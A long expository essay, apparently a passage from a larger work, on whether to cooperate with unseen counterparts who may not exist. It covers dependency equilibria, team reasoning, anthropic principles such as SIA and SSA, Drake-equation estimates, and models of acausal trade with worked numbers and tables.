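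The other way is to be certain that both of you pay. Probabilities conditional on your keeping are then undefined, because you are certain not to keep. Spohn avoids this problem with a sequence of beliefs that approach certainty. For example, the first could be a 99% chance that both pay and a 1% chance that both keep, the second 99.9% and 0.1%, and so on. Paying is worth 9 and keeping is worth 0 at every step, so mutual payment, the limit of the sequence, is a dependency equilibrium. If the room may be empty, paying is worth 10*q* − 1 at each step and keeping is still worth 0, so mutual payment is a dependency equilibrium if *q* is at least 0.1.

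This differs from Robert Aumann's older idea of correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator picks a combination of actions at random and tells each player only their own part. The combination is an equilibrium if no player expects to gain by disobeying. A player who considers disobeying doesn't change their beliefs about what the other will do, so someone told to pay can always gain a unit by keeping. Both players keeping is therefore the only correlated equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma. In Spohn's version, your beliefs about what the other person will do can change with the action you consider.

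Treutlein extends Spohn's dependency equilibrium to Bayesian games, where it can account for uncertainty about who the other players are. He shows that mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium if it leaves every type at least as well off as an ordinary equilibrium would. He also considers players who may not reason like you, and multiplies what each might contribute by the chance that they do reason like you. With two players, this reduces to the earlier rule for *q* × *d* × *b*, where *d* is the chance that the counterpart reasons as you do.

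One of Treutlein's examples shows how a partner with the same values can make cooperation less worthwhile. There are two sets of values, and each player is equally likely to hold either. A player who cooperates produces two units for each set, and a player who doesn't cooperate produces three for their own set and none for the other. With two players, cooperation cannot be a dependency equilibrium. Even if their choices match perfectly, each player expects 4 units from cooperating and 4.5 from not cooperating, because half the time they share the same values and would both do better by pursuing only those. Each additional player adds an expected half unit to the advantage of cooperating, while your own sacrifice stays at one unit, so with ten players universal cooperation can be a dependency equilibrium.

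Treutlein proves that if the beliefs in the sequence contain no correlation between players, the result is an ordinary Bayesian Nash equilibrium. In the two-room case, everyone then keeps, even if they are willing to reason evidentially.

### Too many answers

Spohn proves that any definite pair of choices is a dependency equilibrium if it is at least as good for both players as some Nash equilibrium. Mutual cooperation therefore qualifies, but so do many other outcomes. In his prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, there are dependency equilibria for every overall chance of cooperating from zero to one. Mutual defection always qualifies, because every Nash equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium.

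Some dependency equilibria are worse than any Nash equilibrium. Spohn discusses a game in which Ann and Bob want to attend the same concert but prefer different composers. Suppose Ann is convinced that Bob will be at whichever concert she doesn't choose, and Bob is convinced of the same about Ann. Neither has a reason to change plans, because each expects to be alone at either concert. This is a dependency equilibrium, even though they always miss each other and get nothing.

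Equilibrium tests whether a set of beliefs and choices is consistent. Paying is consistent for someone who expects a likely occupant to match her choice, and keeping is consistent for someone who expects the occupant to choose independently. To decide between them, you need to know which expectation is reasonable, but that is the question about *d* that equilibrium was supposed to help answer.

Spohn answers the charge that correlated choices make no causal sense by saying that they may have a common cause. Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus develop this answer, arguing that it is a fallacy to infer that two choices are statistically independent because neither influences the other. A causal theorist can object that a player's choice starts a new causal chain, so it cannot share a cause with anything. The three reply that a choice is caused by the player's beliefs and desires, which may have a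 shared history with the other player's. The two criminals in the original story had a long career together and plenty of time to form linked beliefs before the police separated them.

This defence works for old accomplices, but you share no history with an unseen counterpart. Treutlein acknowledges that agents cooperating across distant parts of the universe have had no earlier interaction. He appeals instead to the similarity of their decision procedures, which he says one might call a logical dependency or an abstract kind of common cause. Game theory provides the formal framework, but the case for cooperating still depends on whether a shared way of reasoning really links the two agents' choices.

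### Reasoning as a team that may have one member

The economist Michael Bacharach derived cooperation from team reasoning, without assuming any link between the players' choices. A team reasoner asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?", works out which combination of actions would best serve the group, and does her part in it. Bacharach asked what she should do if the others may not be reasoning this way.

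Gold and Sugden's *Theories of Team Agency* (2007) describes Michael Bacharach's answer, which he called circumspect team reasoning. Each player independently has a probability *ω* of seeing the game as a problem for "us". Those who see it that way are team reasoners, and the others defect. The team reasoners compare protocols, which specify what each player will do if they turn out to be a team reasoner, and follow the one with the highest expected payoff for the group.

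In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, you get 4 if you defect on a cooperator, 3 if you both cooperate, 1 if you both defect, and −4 if you cooperate with a defector. If the group's payoff is the average of its two members' payoffs, as it is in one of Bacharach's illustrations, the group gets 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, and 0 if only one cooperates.

If the protocol is to defect, the group gets 1 for certain. If the protocol is to cooperate, both members cooperate with probability *ω*², which gives the group 3, and both defect with probability (1 − *ω*)², which gives it 1. Otherwise one cooperates and the other defects, and the group gets 0. The expected payoff is therefore 3*ω*² + (1 − *ω*)², which is more than 1 only when *ω* is above one half. For example, it is 1.24 when *ω* is 0.6 and 0.84 when *ω* is 0.4.

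The calculation has to include the pairs in which the other player is the team reasoner and you are the defector. You can rule these pairs out once you know that you are a team reasoner, but they still lower the protocol's average payoff. If you leave them out, so that only the other player is in doubt, cooperating seems to be worth 3*ω* to the group, against 1 for defecting, and the threshold drops to one third. But if *ω* is 0.4 and every team reasoner thinks like this, they will all cooperate and bring the group's average down from 1 to 0.84.

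Since each player becomes a team reasoner independently, the other person's choice matches yours no more often than chance, and *d* is zero. The rule for a self-interested agent still holds. At an *ω* of 0.6, cooperating gets you 0.2 on average and defecting gets you 2.8. A team reasoner accepts the lower average because she no longer judges her choice by her own total.

Gold and Sugden argue that someone who asks what "we" should do is doing more than caring about the group. Take a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 10, 8, 6 and 0, where the group's average is 8 if both cooperate, 6 if both defect, and 5 if only one cooperates. Two people who each wanted the highest average but decided separately would do best to match each other's choice. As in the stag hunt, neither could tell what to do without predicting the other. Someone who asks what "we" should do can choose the pair of actions directly.

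A keeper and an empty room are equally bad for someone who cares only about her own total, but not for a team reasoner. Paying a keeper turns one unit into ten and raises the group's total by nine, so in the two rooms a team reasoner should pay any occupant, however small *ω* is. Paying into an empty room benefits nobody. If the group's payoff is the total for whoever exists, she should pay when 10*q* is greater than 1, so *q* must exceed 0.1. A self-interested follower of EDT would need the same *q* if the only possible occupant were an exact copy.

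It is less clear what would make someone think of a merely possible person as part of "us". Gold and Sugden report that 40% to 50% of people typically cooperate in anonymous prisoner's dilemmas played once for money. Bacharach explained such figures by supposing that people can see the game as a problem either for "me" or for "us". Even if every cooperator in those experiments was a team reasoner, *ω* was at most one half, the value required in the example with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and −4. Those players also knew that they had a partner, whereas a merely possible partner may not exist.

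The economist Robert Sugden's theory is stricter. As Gold describes it, you act as a member of a team only if you have reason to believe that the others identify with the team and will act on the same reasoning. People can get that assurance from public commitments or from long experience of how others behave. An unseen counterpart can offer neither, so a follower of Sugden's theory would keep the unit even if *q* were 1. Bacharach's team reasoners cooperate without this assurance, so they sometimes cooperate with a defector.

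## What grounds are there for a prior over counterparts?

The two-room example specified its probabilities. Outside it, nobody tells you the chance *q* that a counterpart exists, and you can't estimate it by counting counterparts, because you have never observed one. You have to estimate *q* from things you do know something about.

Four conditions must hold for an unseen counterpart to matter to your choice. Agents must exist beyond your reach, one of them must face a choice that matches yours, it must notice the match, and its choice must be able to affect something you care about. The third condition is needed because an agent that sees only what it would give up has no reason to weigh what you might do. Suppose you give these conditions probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, each assuming that the earlier ones hold. The product is 0.054. If the benefit is ten times what you would give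 up, that probability is too low to justify the sacrifice, even if the counterpart would be an exact copy of you.

Errors multiply along with the probabilities. If every figure is half what it should be, the product is sixteen times too small. The figure for noticing also needs care, because the earlier *d* of 0.064 already allowed for strangers who have never thought about copies and correlations. Their thoughtlessness can lower either *q* or *d*, but lowering both would count it twice.

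You will also get too small a product if you treat the conditions as independent. Suppose agents certainly exist and are equally likely to be sophisticated or simple. A sophisticated agent meets each of the other three conditions nine times in ten, and a simple one meets each of them one time in ten. Each of the three then has an overall probability of 0.5, and multiplying them gives 0.125. The true probability of meeting all three is 0.365, because an agent that meets one condition is probably sophisticated and so will probably meet the rest.

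A subtler mistake is to multiply single best guesses when you are very unsure of each. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) illustrates this with a galaxy of 100 billion stars, where the chance of intelligent life at each star is the product of nine factors, each anywhere from 0 to 0.2. If you use the midpoint, 0.1, for all nine, you expect a hundred civilisations, and the chance of an empty galaxy is about 3.7 × 10<sup>−44</sup>. If you instead let each factor vary over its range, that chance rises to 21.45%, because the calculation now includes cases where a few low factors leave the galaxy empty.

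### One counterpart or many

So far *q* has been the chance of a single counterpart, but there may be many. If each one that pays adds ten units to your account, the expected number of counterparts replaces *q* in the rule *q* × *d* × *b* > *c*.

An even chance of exactly one counterpart gives an expected number of 0.5, while a 1% chance of a thousand gives 10. If *d* is 0.1, the expected return on your unit is half a unit in the first case and ten units in the second. It is therefore better to keep your unit in the first case and pay it in the second, even though in the second you are 99% sure that you have no counterparts.

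Estimates of the number of civilisations have this lopsided shape. In the main model of Sandberg and colleagues, the average number in our galaxy is 27 million and the median is 0.32. More than half of the probability is on values below one, and nearly all of the average comes from the minority of cases in which the galaxy is very crowded.

The expected number matters this much only if gifts add up. Suppose each giver sends ten units to one other person chosen at random. If everyone gives, you receive one gift on average whether there is one other person or a thousand, because a larger group has more givers but also more people for them to choose from. The chance that anyone else exists is then what matters.

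### Does your own offer count as evidence?

You have one observation to go on, which is that you received an offer. Suppose a fair coin decided whether one person or a hundred would receive an offer, and only the recipients exist. Given that you received one, how likely is it that a hundred people did?

Bostrom and Ćirković define two principles in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption* that give different answers. Under the **self-indication assumption (SIA)**, your existence favours each hypothesis in proportion to the number of observers it implies. The group of a hundred gets a weight of 0.5 × 100 and the lone person gets 0.5 × 1, so the chance of the larger group is 100/101, or about 99%. Under the **self-sampling assumption (SSA)**, you reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, meaning the observers you might have turned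 out to be. Everyone in the class has an offer whichever way the coin fell, so having one is no evidence about how it fell, and the chance of the larger group stays at 1/2.

In a thousand tosses, about 500 would produce one person each and about 500 would produce a hundred each, for a total of about 50,500 people, of whom about 50,000 would be in a large group. The probability that SIA assigns to being in a large group matches the share of people who are in one, while the probability that SSA assigns matches the share of tosses that produce a large group.

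The two principles agree if all hundred people exist either way and the coin only settles how many of them get the offer. Your chance of an offer would then have been 1% if only one person was to get it and 100% if everyone was, so both principles give a probability of 100/101 that everyone got it. SSA can also give an answer between 1/2 and 100/101. Suppose the original case also includes ten bystanders who exist either way and never receive offers. SSA gives the larger group a probability of 1/2 if your reference class excludes them, but 10/11 if it includes them, because one person in eleven then gets an offer in the small case and ten in eleven in the large one. Bostrom and Ćirković admit that the choice of reference class is "far from innocent".

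The two principles often agree on whether to pay. In the original case, you expect about 98 others under SIA and 49.5 under SSA, which are only a factor of two apart. The gap is wider when the larger group has a low prior. If that prior is one in a million, SIA raises the group's probability to about one in ten thousand, while SSA leaves it unchanged. With a benefit of 1,000 and a *d* of 0.5, the expected return on the unit you pay is then about 5 under SIA and 0.05 under SSA.

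Your own existence can be evidence, according to *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024), although this may seem suspect because you could never have observed the opposite. The paper derives the update for a single universe whose physical constants determine how likely observers are. If that likelihood could equally well have been anything from 0 to 1, its average is 1/2 before you take your existence into account and 2/3 afterwards.

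### When players do not know how many are playing

Game theorists reached a similar result without discussing existence. Milchtaich, in *Random-Player Games*, considers a game that is equally likely to have one player or a million identical players. He puts the odds that a given player has other players in the game at a million to one, and says it is wrong to put the probability at one half. His general rule is that the probability a player assigns to there being *n* − 1 others is proportional to *n* times the prior probability that the game has *n* players. Applied to the coin that chose between one offer and a hundred, this rule gives a probability of 100/101 for a hundred offers, the same as SIA.

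Roger Myerson's *Population uncertainty and Poisson games* (1998) identifies a special case in which a player's beliefs about everyone else are the same as an outsider's beliefs about the whole game. He calls this property environmental equivalence. It arises when a great many potential players each have a small, independent chance of taking part, so the number who do follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare independent events. If the average is two, an outsider expects two players, and someone who is playing expects two others, or three players in all. Milchtaich's rule shows that only the Poisson distribution has this property. If one player and three players were equally likely, an outsider would again expect two, but a player would expect only 1.5 others.

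In the Poisson case, finding yourself on a planet that produced a civilisation is evidence about other planets only because you don't know the rate at which planets produce them, and a success is more likely if the rate is high. If you knew the rate, and each planet was independent of the rest, your own planet's success would be no evidence about the others.

None of this proves SIA. A potential player who misses out on an auction still exists and can observe that he isn't bidding, so a player who does take part has ordinary evidence that the auction is large. Followers of SSA accept that inference, but they object to treating people who would never have existed as though they had been waiting to be picked.

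### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom and Ćirković press this objection with a story set in 2100. Physicists have narrowed the field to two theories they consider equally plausible. The first implies that the cosmos holds a trillion trillion observers, and the second implies that it holds a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because by SIA the second theory is already a trillion times more likely. Bostrom and Ćirković regard this as close to a refutation of SIA.

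The physicist Ken Olum accepts that the philosopher would be right if the two theories had equal prior probabilities, but he doubts that they should. He compares them to a stranger's offer to pay you ten dollars tomorrow for one dollar today. You would decline even if the stranger promised ten million, so your trust in him must fall at least as fast as his promise grows. Perhaps a theory should likewise lose prior probability in proportion to the size of the universe it describes, which would cancel the boost from SIA.

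Bostrom and Ćirković reply with a second story, in which two theories agree about the size of the cosmos but differ a trillionfold in how densely observers fill it, so a penalty on size doesn't change their relative odds. The philosopher bets ten thousand dollars to one thousand on the denser theory and loses when an experiment favours the other one. The experiment had only a one in a million chance of misleading, but his odds before it were a trillion to one. They are still a million to one in favour of the denser theory, so he accepts the same bet again.

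SSA leads to equally bold conclusions. Suppose the organisers fill numbered rooms in order, starting from 1, and you learn that you are in room 1. You were certain to be there if you are alone, but had a 1% chance if there are a hundred of you, so a follower of SSA becomes 99% sure of being alone. A follower of SIA, who was 99% sure of having company before learning the room number, is now only 50% sure. The doomsday argument applies the same reasoning to humanity. You are roughly the 70 billionth human. Under SSA, that rank is a thousand times more probable if there will be 200 billion humans in total than if there will be 200 trillion, so you should become much more confident that humanity will go extinct early.

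*The Unpresumptuous Philosopher* makes this comparison with a sleeper whom experimenters wake either once or a million times, wiping her memory in between. It concludes that a follower of SSA is as presumptuous as a follower of SIA, so the charge can't count against SIA alone. That seems fair. Bostrom and Ćirković reject SIA and also hold that SSA is correct only in special cases, because your reference class may change with what you know. Their view avoids the worst conclusions of both principles, but you still have to choose a reference class, and the example of the ten bystanders showed how much can depend on that choice.

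### What astronomy can add

The Drake equation, the usual tool for estimating how many civilisations exist, multiplies seven factors, from the rate at which stars form to how long a civilisation sends out signals. It leaves out agents that could matter here, because an unseen counterpart need not send signals, or even exist at the same time as you. It also covers only the first of the four conditions, that agents exist.

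Sandberg and colleagues replaced the usual single guess for each factor with a range that reflects how little anyone knows. They put the chance that we are alone at 52% for our galaxy and 38% for the observable universe. The failure to detect any other civilisation raises these figures to 53–99.6% for the galaxy and 39–85% for the observable universe, depending on how visible one assumes civilisations would be.

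Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, rebuilt the model and, before taking the silence into account, put the chance that we are alone at 48% for the galaxy and 26% for the observable universe. They then treated humanity as a data point. If the expected number of civilisations in the observable universe were below 0.051, the chance of even one existing would be below 5%, so they discarded all such values. This lowered the chance that we are alone to 32% for the galaxy and 2.4% for the observable universe.

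That revision depends on a disputed step. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that we were bound to find life on our own planet however rare life is, so finding it is no evidence of how common life is. Baak and Snoek follow Daniel Whitmire, who replies that one should consider how probable the evidence was before it came about. If a coin has landed heads ten times, you don't give that run a probability of one because it has happened. Baak and Snoek acknowledge that this use of the argument is controversial. They leave out the silence, which would shift the estimate in the opposite direction, and note that the results depend heavily on how one models the origin of life, where the uncertainty spans dozens of orders of magnitude.

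Their evidence is also weaker than the evidence a follower of SIA would use. They suppose an expected number of one civilisation and calculate a 42% chance of a second, given that there is at least one. If you instead condition on a civilisation having arisen on your own planet, as Milchtaich's rule requires, the chance that there are others is 63%. The figures differ because of the familiar distinction between counting worlds and counting observers.

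*Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* shows how strongly SIA can favour the existence of unseen civilisations. Suppose that civilisations arise once in every 10<sup>10</sup>, 10<sup>20</sup> or 10<sup>30</sup> stars, and that the observable universe has about 10<sup>22</sup> stars. The highest rate would give 10<sup>12</sup> civilisations, at least one of which would almost certainly have reached us by now. We see no sign of any, which rules that rate out. The middle rate gives about a hundred civilisations, few enough for us to have missed them. The lowest gives one in a hundred million regions the size of the observable universe. If the middle and lowest rates have equal prior probability, SIA makes the middle one 10<sup>10</sup> times more likely, so you should be almost certain that others exist.

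You can reach the same policy without SIA. In a large enough universe, civilisations like ours exist at either rate, but there are 10<sup>10</sup> times as many at the middle one. If you follow EDT or FDT and care about the total good done everywhere, your decision matters that much more at the middle rate, because so many others are making it too. Someone who already counts these copies in the stakes should be wary of counting them again in the probability. The two routes can also give different results. A commenter on the same post compares two theories. On the first, only planets almost exactly like Earth have inhabitants, but they always do. On the second, every planet has an even chance of life. SIA doubles the weight of the first relative to the second, because the first makes it certain that a planet like ours has people on it. An agent who counts everyone that reasons as she does,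 wherever they evolved, gives far more weight to the second.

### Beyond the observable universe

All these percentages cover only the observable universe, the region from which light has had time to reach us. We could be the only civilisation in that region and still have counterparts beyond it. Even at the lowest of the three rates, a universe with 10<sup>10</sup> times as many stars as the observable part would contain about a hundred civilisations.

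The physicist Max Tegmark is the best-known advocate of the view that space extends far beyond what we can see, perhaps without end. Measurements of the universe's density fit a space with no overall curvature, and the simplest space of that kind is infinite. Matter also looks much the same in every direction on the largest scales. If that pattern continues forever, and each region has some fixed chance of producing agents, however small, there are infinitely many agents. But space could still be finite, closed by a curvature too slight to have been measured so far, and nobody can check that matter stays uniform past the horizon. Bostrom and Ćirković wrote in 2003 that most cosmologists probably thought the cosmos was infinite.

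A universe that large weakens Baak and Snoek's argument. At least one civilisation would almost certainly exist even if civilisations arose at very low rates, so the existence of one no longer counts against those rates. Only an update on your own particular existence would still favour higher rates. This hardly matters for the problem of the unseen counterpart, because a universe that large almost certainly contains other agents. The remaining uncertainty is about the other three conditions, on which astronomy provides no evidence: whether distant agents face a matching choice, notice it, and can affect what you care about.

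### Would other agents think of this?

One argument is that capable agents would notice the possibility of a bargain that benefits both sides without any contact, since agents with goals tend to look for better ways of reaching them. The reasoning needs only a little game theory and probability, which anyone with mathematics could rediscover. The evidence about the universe is also available to everyone. *On Bayesian inference considerations and other issues concerning Drake's equation of Astrosociobiology* (2025) assumes that any sentient member of a "cosmic community" would estimate the physical factors as a human would and reach similar values. If so, others can infer that we might exist in the same way that we infer they might.

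The human record gives this limited support. People had mathematics for millennia before anyone described the prisoner's dilemma in 1950, and discussion of counterparts that may not exist is more recent still. A species could spend most of its history without noticing the argument, though later and more capable agents would be more likely to notice it. Agents who notice it may still reject it. If the right theory of choice turns out to be causal decision theory, agents who converge on it will all keep the unit.

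Convergence also gives distant agents evidence only about what is typical. Armstrong points out that in acausal trade the others know nothing about you. They may have worked out how often life evolves, and perhaps run some simulations, but they have only a statistical picture. If you are an unusual sort of agent, they can't learn that you exist, so they can't decide to do more for you.

Your own existence gives agents of other types no reason to think that your type is common. Suppose your type makes up either one in a thousand of all agents or one in a trillion, and that the two are equally likely from the outside. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you and others of your type may conclude that the figure is almost certainly one in a thousand. Everyone else has only the prior, in which your type makes up about one agent in two thousand on average, and will give your type little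 attention. Armstrong concludes that you would trade mostly with your own type.

An unusual agent also has less to lose by refusing to cooperate. Armstrong imagines that humanity hands all power to one person, whose way of making decisions happens to be unconnected with everybody else's. Distant agents deal with humanity as they expect it to be, so this person can refuse without changing what those agents do. Humanity can't plan to benefit this way, because distant agents would expect a planned exception and allow for it. If all agents are unusual enough and want different enough things, there may be no acausal trade at all.

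This reply weakens some bargains more than others. An agent with rare values has little reason to expect that anyone is serving those values. The reply barely weakens the bargain for an agent whose values and way of reasoning are ordinary, because distant agents would predict that such agents exist. An agent that has seen only one civilisation can't be sure whether its own values and reasoning are rare or ordinary.

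### Indifference and simplicity

When evidence runs out, you might fall back on the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to every possibility you have no reason to prefer, but the result depends on how you divide up the possibilities. If you ask only whether a counterpart exists and faces a matching game, *q* is 1/2. You could equally well ask four questions: whether agents exist, whether one meets a matching choice, whether it notices, and whether it can affect what you care about. With an even chance of yes each time, *q* is 1/16. If *d* is 0.5 and the benefit is ten, the expected return on your unit is 2.5 with the first division and about 0.31 with the second. You should therefore give up the unit in the first case and keep it in the second, even though you have the same information in both.

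The same thing happens with quantities. Suppose you know only that the chance of intelligent life arising on a suitable planet is between 10<sup>−30</sup> and 1. If you spread your probability evenly over that interval, you will be 99.9% sure that the chance is above one in a thousand, but if you give each power of ten an equal share, you will be only 10% sure. Sandberg and colleagues discuss an argument of Tegmark's that applies the second method to the distance between neighbouring civilisations. If the possible distances cover many more powers of ten than the observable universe does, our nearest neighbours are probably too far away to observe.

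A third option puts most of the probability near the two extremes. The physicist Edwin Jaynes motivated it with the example of an unknown substance, which will presumably dissolve in water nearly every time or hardly ever. Centauri Dreams' *The Odds on an Empty Cosmos* (2024) describes how the astronomers David Kipping and Geraint Lewis applied this reasoning to whether we are alone. Under such a prior, life is probably either almost everywhere or almost nowhere. Each of these methods is a reasonable way to express ignorance, but they give different probabilities that counterparts exist. Some philosophers conclude that you shouldn't commit to a single probability at all.

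A simplicity prior gives more probability to hypotheses that take less to describe. In one version, each extra binary digit in the shortest description halves the probability, so twenty extra digits reduce it by a factor of about a million. Bostrom and Ćirković argue that simplicity does not count against a universe full of counterparts. They reject Olum's penalty on size because scientists use Occam's razor against extra mechanisms and free parameters, not extra matter. A few short laws that produce a vast universe are simpler than the same laws with an added rule to stop it after one planet.

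Simplicity therefore favours counterparts that arise from the same general causes as you did over ones that a storyteller would have to specify in detail, such as a being that exists only to reward people who hop on one leg. The later discussion of predictors that reward opposite choices relies partly on this ranking. Simplicity is less useful for estimating *q*, because the length of a description depends on the language you write it in. If one person's language takes ten more binary digits than another's to describe the same hypothesis, the two will disagree about its probability by a factor of about a thousand. In the two rooms, a factor of ten is enough to reverse the decision.

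## How much should one give to a counterpart that may not exist?

The choice in the two rooms is all or nothing. Suppose instead that you can give any amount, and each additional unit is a greater loss to you than the last. A lower *q* may then mean giving less rather than nothing.

Armstrong considers two agents who can each raise the other's utility. If you have already raised the other agent's utility by *x*, raising it further lowers your own by *x* per unit. Your loss is therefore almost zero at first, but once you have given a full unit, giving more would lower your utility by as much as it raises the other agent's. Giving an amount *g* lowers your utility by *g*²/2 in total.

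Suppose the other agent, if it exists, gives what you give. If you give *g*, you expect to receive *qg* and you lose *g*²/2, so your expected gain is *qg* − *g*²/2. This is largest when *g* equals *q*, because beyond that point you lose more on each further unit than the *q* you expect back. When you give *q*, you lose *q*²/2 and receive *q* with probability *q*, which is worth *q*², so your expected net gain is *q*²/2.

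| *q* | Each agent gives | Cost | Expected receipt | Expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

Halving *q* cuts the gain to a quarter, which Armstrong calls the double decrease. Doubt lowers the gain twice because your partner may not exist, and a partner that does exist has the same doubt about you and so gives less. When *q* is 0.1, the partner exists one time in ten and gives a tenth of what it would give if it were sure you existed.

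To separate the two effects, suppose the organisers announce whether both rooms are occupied before anyone gives. If both are, each person gives one unit and gains 0.5; otherwise, nobody gives. Your expected gain before the announcement is *q*/2, which is 0.25 when *q* is 0.5 and 0.05 when *q* is 0.1. Without the announcement it is 0.125 and 0.005, so not knowing reduces your expected gain by half in the first case and by nine tenths in the second. Giving less is still the right response to not knowing, because if both of you gave a full unit regardless, you would gain nothing on average when *q* is 0.5 and lose 0.4 when *q* is 0.1.

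### What the result assumes

In this example you should give something whenever *q* is positive, because you give up almost nothing for the first bit of help. In the original two rooms, you give up a tenth of a unit for each unit of help, however much you give, so you should give as much as you can if *q* × *d* is above 0.1 and nothing if it is below. In a mixed case, there is a threshold for giving anything, and above it the right amount rises with *q*. If the amount you give up per unit of help starts at 0.1 and rises from there, and the other agent is sure to match you, you should give 0.4 when *q* is 0.5 and nothing when *q* is 0.1.

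The result also assumes full dependence. If an occupant instead matches your gift with probability *d*, and otherwise gives an amount unrelated to yours, each further unit you give brings back only *qd* on average, so you should stop at *qd*. With a *q* of 0.5 and a *d* of 0.64, you give 0.32 and gain about 0.051, less than half of what you would gain with an exact copy. Like doubt about whether the occupant exists, doubt about the link reduces both how much you should give and your average gain per unit given.

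Armstrong also assumes that the two agents face the same costs, are equally unsure of each other and split the gains equally. These assumptions make it easy to say what each should give. When one agent is much more likely to exist than the other, the two may disagree about what exchange is fair.

As before, having more possible partners helps only if their gifts add up. With a thousand of them, each with a *q* of 0.1, you gain 5 if helping each one has a separate cost. If the cost depends on the total that each agent gives, you again gain 0.005.

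### When one agent is likelier to exist

Suppose that, before anyone knows who exists, Alice has a 0.8 chance of existing and Bob independently has a 0.2 chance. Armstrong considers several rules they might follow.

Under the rule Armstrong calls "waiting souls", representatives of Alice and Bob bargain before the universe begins, without knowing whether either will exist. If they gave both utilities equal weight, each agent who came to exist would give one unit. But then someone with a one in a trillion chance of existing would have as strong a claim as someone certain to exist, and would abruptly lose that claim if the chance fell to zero. Armstrong thinks it is better to weight each utility by the probability that its owner exists. If that probability is 0.8 for Alice and 0.2 for Bob, Alice gives until each additional unit would lower her own utility by 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and Bob gives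 until it would lower his by 0.8/0.2, or 4.

Under this rule, there is no double decrease. If Alice and Bob were equally likely to exist, each would give one unit, however small the chance, because each would serve the other's wishes even if the other did not exist. A separate dispute is whether an agent that does exist has any reason to honour such a bargain.

In the rule he calls "existing souls", a utility counts only if its owner exists at some time. Alice therefore gives until her loss per unit equals the chance that Bob exists, given that she does. If *q*<sub>1</sub> is the chance that Alice exists and *q*<sub>12</sub> is the chance that both do, that conditional chance is *q*<sub>12</sub>/*q*<sub>1</sub>, or 0.16/0.8 = 0.2. The same calculation for Bob gives 0.8. If they were equally likely to exist, the result would be the double decrease again.

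How much Alice and Bob should give depends on how their existence is connected. If they could never both exist, neither would give anything. If they always existed together, each would give a full unit, even if the chance of their existing was one in a million, because each could infer the other's existence from their own.

A variant counts only existing agents and weights their utilities by how likely they were to exist. This favours the likelier agent even more.

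| Rule | Alice gives | Bob gives |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting souls, equal weights | 1 | 1 |
| Waiting souls, weighted by probability | 0.25 | 4 |
| Existing souls, equal weights | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Existing souls, weighted by probability | 0.05 | 3.2 |

In the third row, Bob would be better off not taking part. If he exists, he expects to receive 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16, but loses 0.32 by giving. Alice expects to gain 0.14. Armstrong notes that some agents may join only if they expect to do better than they would without trade. That would make any double decrease worse, because agents like Bob would drop out and leave the others with fewer partners.

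### Many agents of different types

With many possible agents, you need to know what kinds there are and how common each kind is. In Treutlein's model, a player's type covers both what it values and the situation it is in. If utilities add up across players, the expected utility of a player of type *t* is

*EU<sub>t</sub>* = *u<sub>t,t</sub>* + (*n* − 1) × Σ *p*(*t′* | *t*) × *u<sub>t′,t</sub>*.

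Here *n* is the number of players, and *u<sub>t′,t</sub>* is the utility that one player of type *t′* produces for a player of type *t*. The first term, *u<sub>t,t</sub>*, is the utility you produce for yourself. The posterior belief *p*(*t′* | *t*) is the probability that a player who has learned its own type is *t* assigns to any other given player being of type *t′*. Σ adds up the products for every type *t′*, including your own.

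Suppose there are 1,001 players of two types, and you think each other player has a 75% chance of sharing your type. If everyone produces one unit for their own type and nothing for the other, you expect 1 + 1,000 × 0.75, or 751 units, of which your own contribution is a negligible part. If you compromise by also serving the other type, most of your loss comes from other players of your type doing the same.

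Compromise is worthwhile if you expect to gain more from the other type's cooperation than you lose from your own type's. In the earlier example with two sets of values, each cooperator gave up one unit of value to their own side and produced two for the other. This was worthwhile with enough players because the two sides were equally common. If you think only a quarter of players are of the other type, you expect to gain 0.5 units and lose 0.75 per player, so compromise isn't worthwhile however many players there are.

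Treutlein's discount for players who may not reason as you do doesn't affect your choice if it is the same for every type and *n* is large, because the gains and losses shrink together. It can matter if you think people who share your values are also more likely to share your reasoning. Suppose the two types are equally common, but half of your own type reason as you do and only a tenth of the other type do. You should then choose as if only one player in six were of the other type.

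### How quickly the gains disappear

Treutlein applies the formula to two types who divide their resources between their own goals and each other's. In the first model, each player has one unit of resources, and spending *y* on a goal produces √*y* of utility. If *p* is your belief that another player shares your type, and the other type is equally confident about its own, the proportional gain from cooperating is

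√(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²) / *p* − 1.

In the second model, each player has *r* units of resources, and spending *y* units on a goal produces log *y* of utility. The gain is then

[*p* log(*pr*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)*r*)] / (*p* log *r*) − 1.

This table gives the share of resources each player spends on the other type's goals and the gain compared with everyone pursuing only their own goals.

| Belief in the other type, 1 − *p* | Square root: share given | Square root: gain | Logarithm: share given | Logarithm: gain, *r* = 100 | Logarithm: gain, *r* = 10<sup>9</sup> |
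|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 41% | 50% | 70% | 93% |
| 0.25 | 10% | 5% | 25% | 17% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 10% | 3% | 9% |

The square-root model shows the double decrease. When belief in the other type falls from 0.25 to 0.1, the gain falls to about a ninth of what it was. In the logarithmic model with a billion units of resources, the same drop in belief reduces the gain only to about a third.

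The difference comes from how much good a small gift can do. With logarithmic returns, the share you give equals the probability you assign to the other type. A share of only ten units out of a hundred still produces half as much utility as all hundred would. Treutlein links this model to Eric Drexler's idea of a "Paretotopia", in which reaching a deal at all matters far more to everyone than getting a larger share of it.

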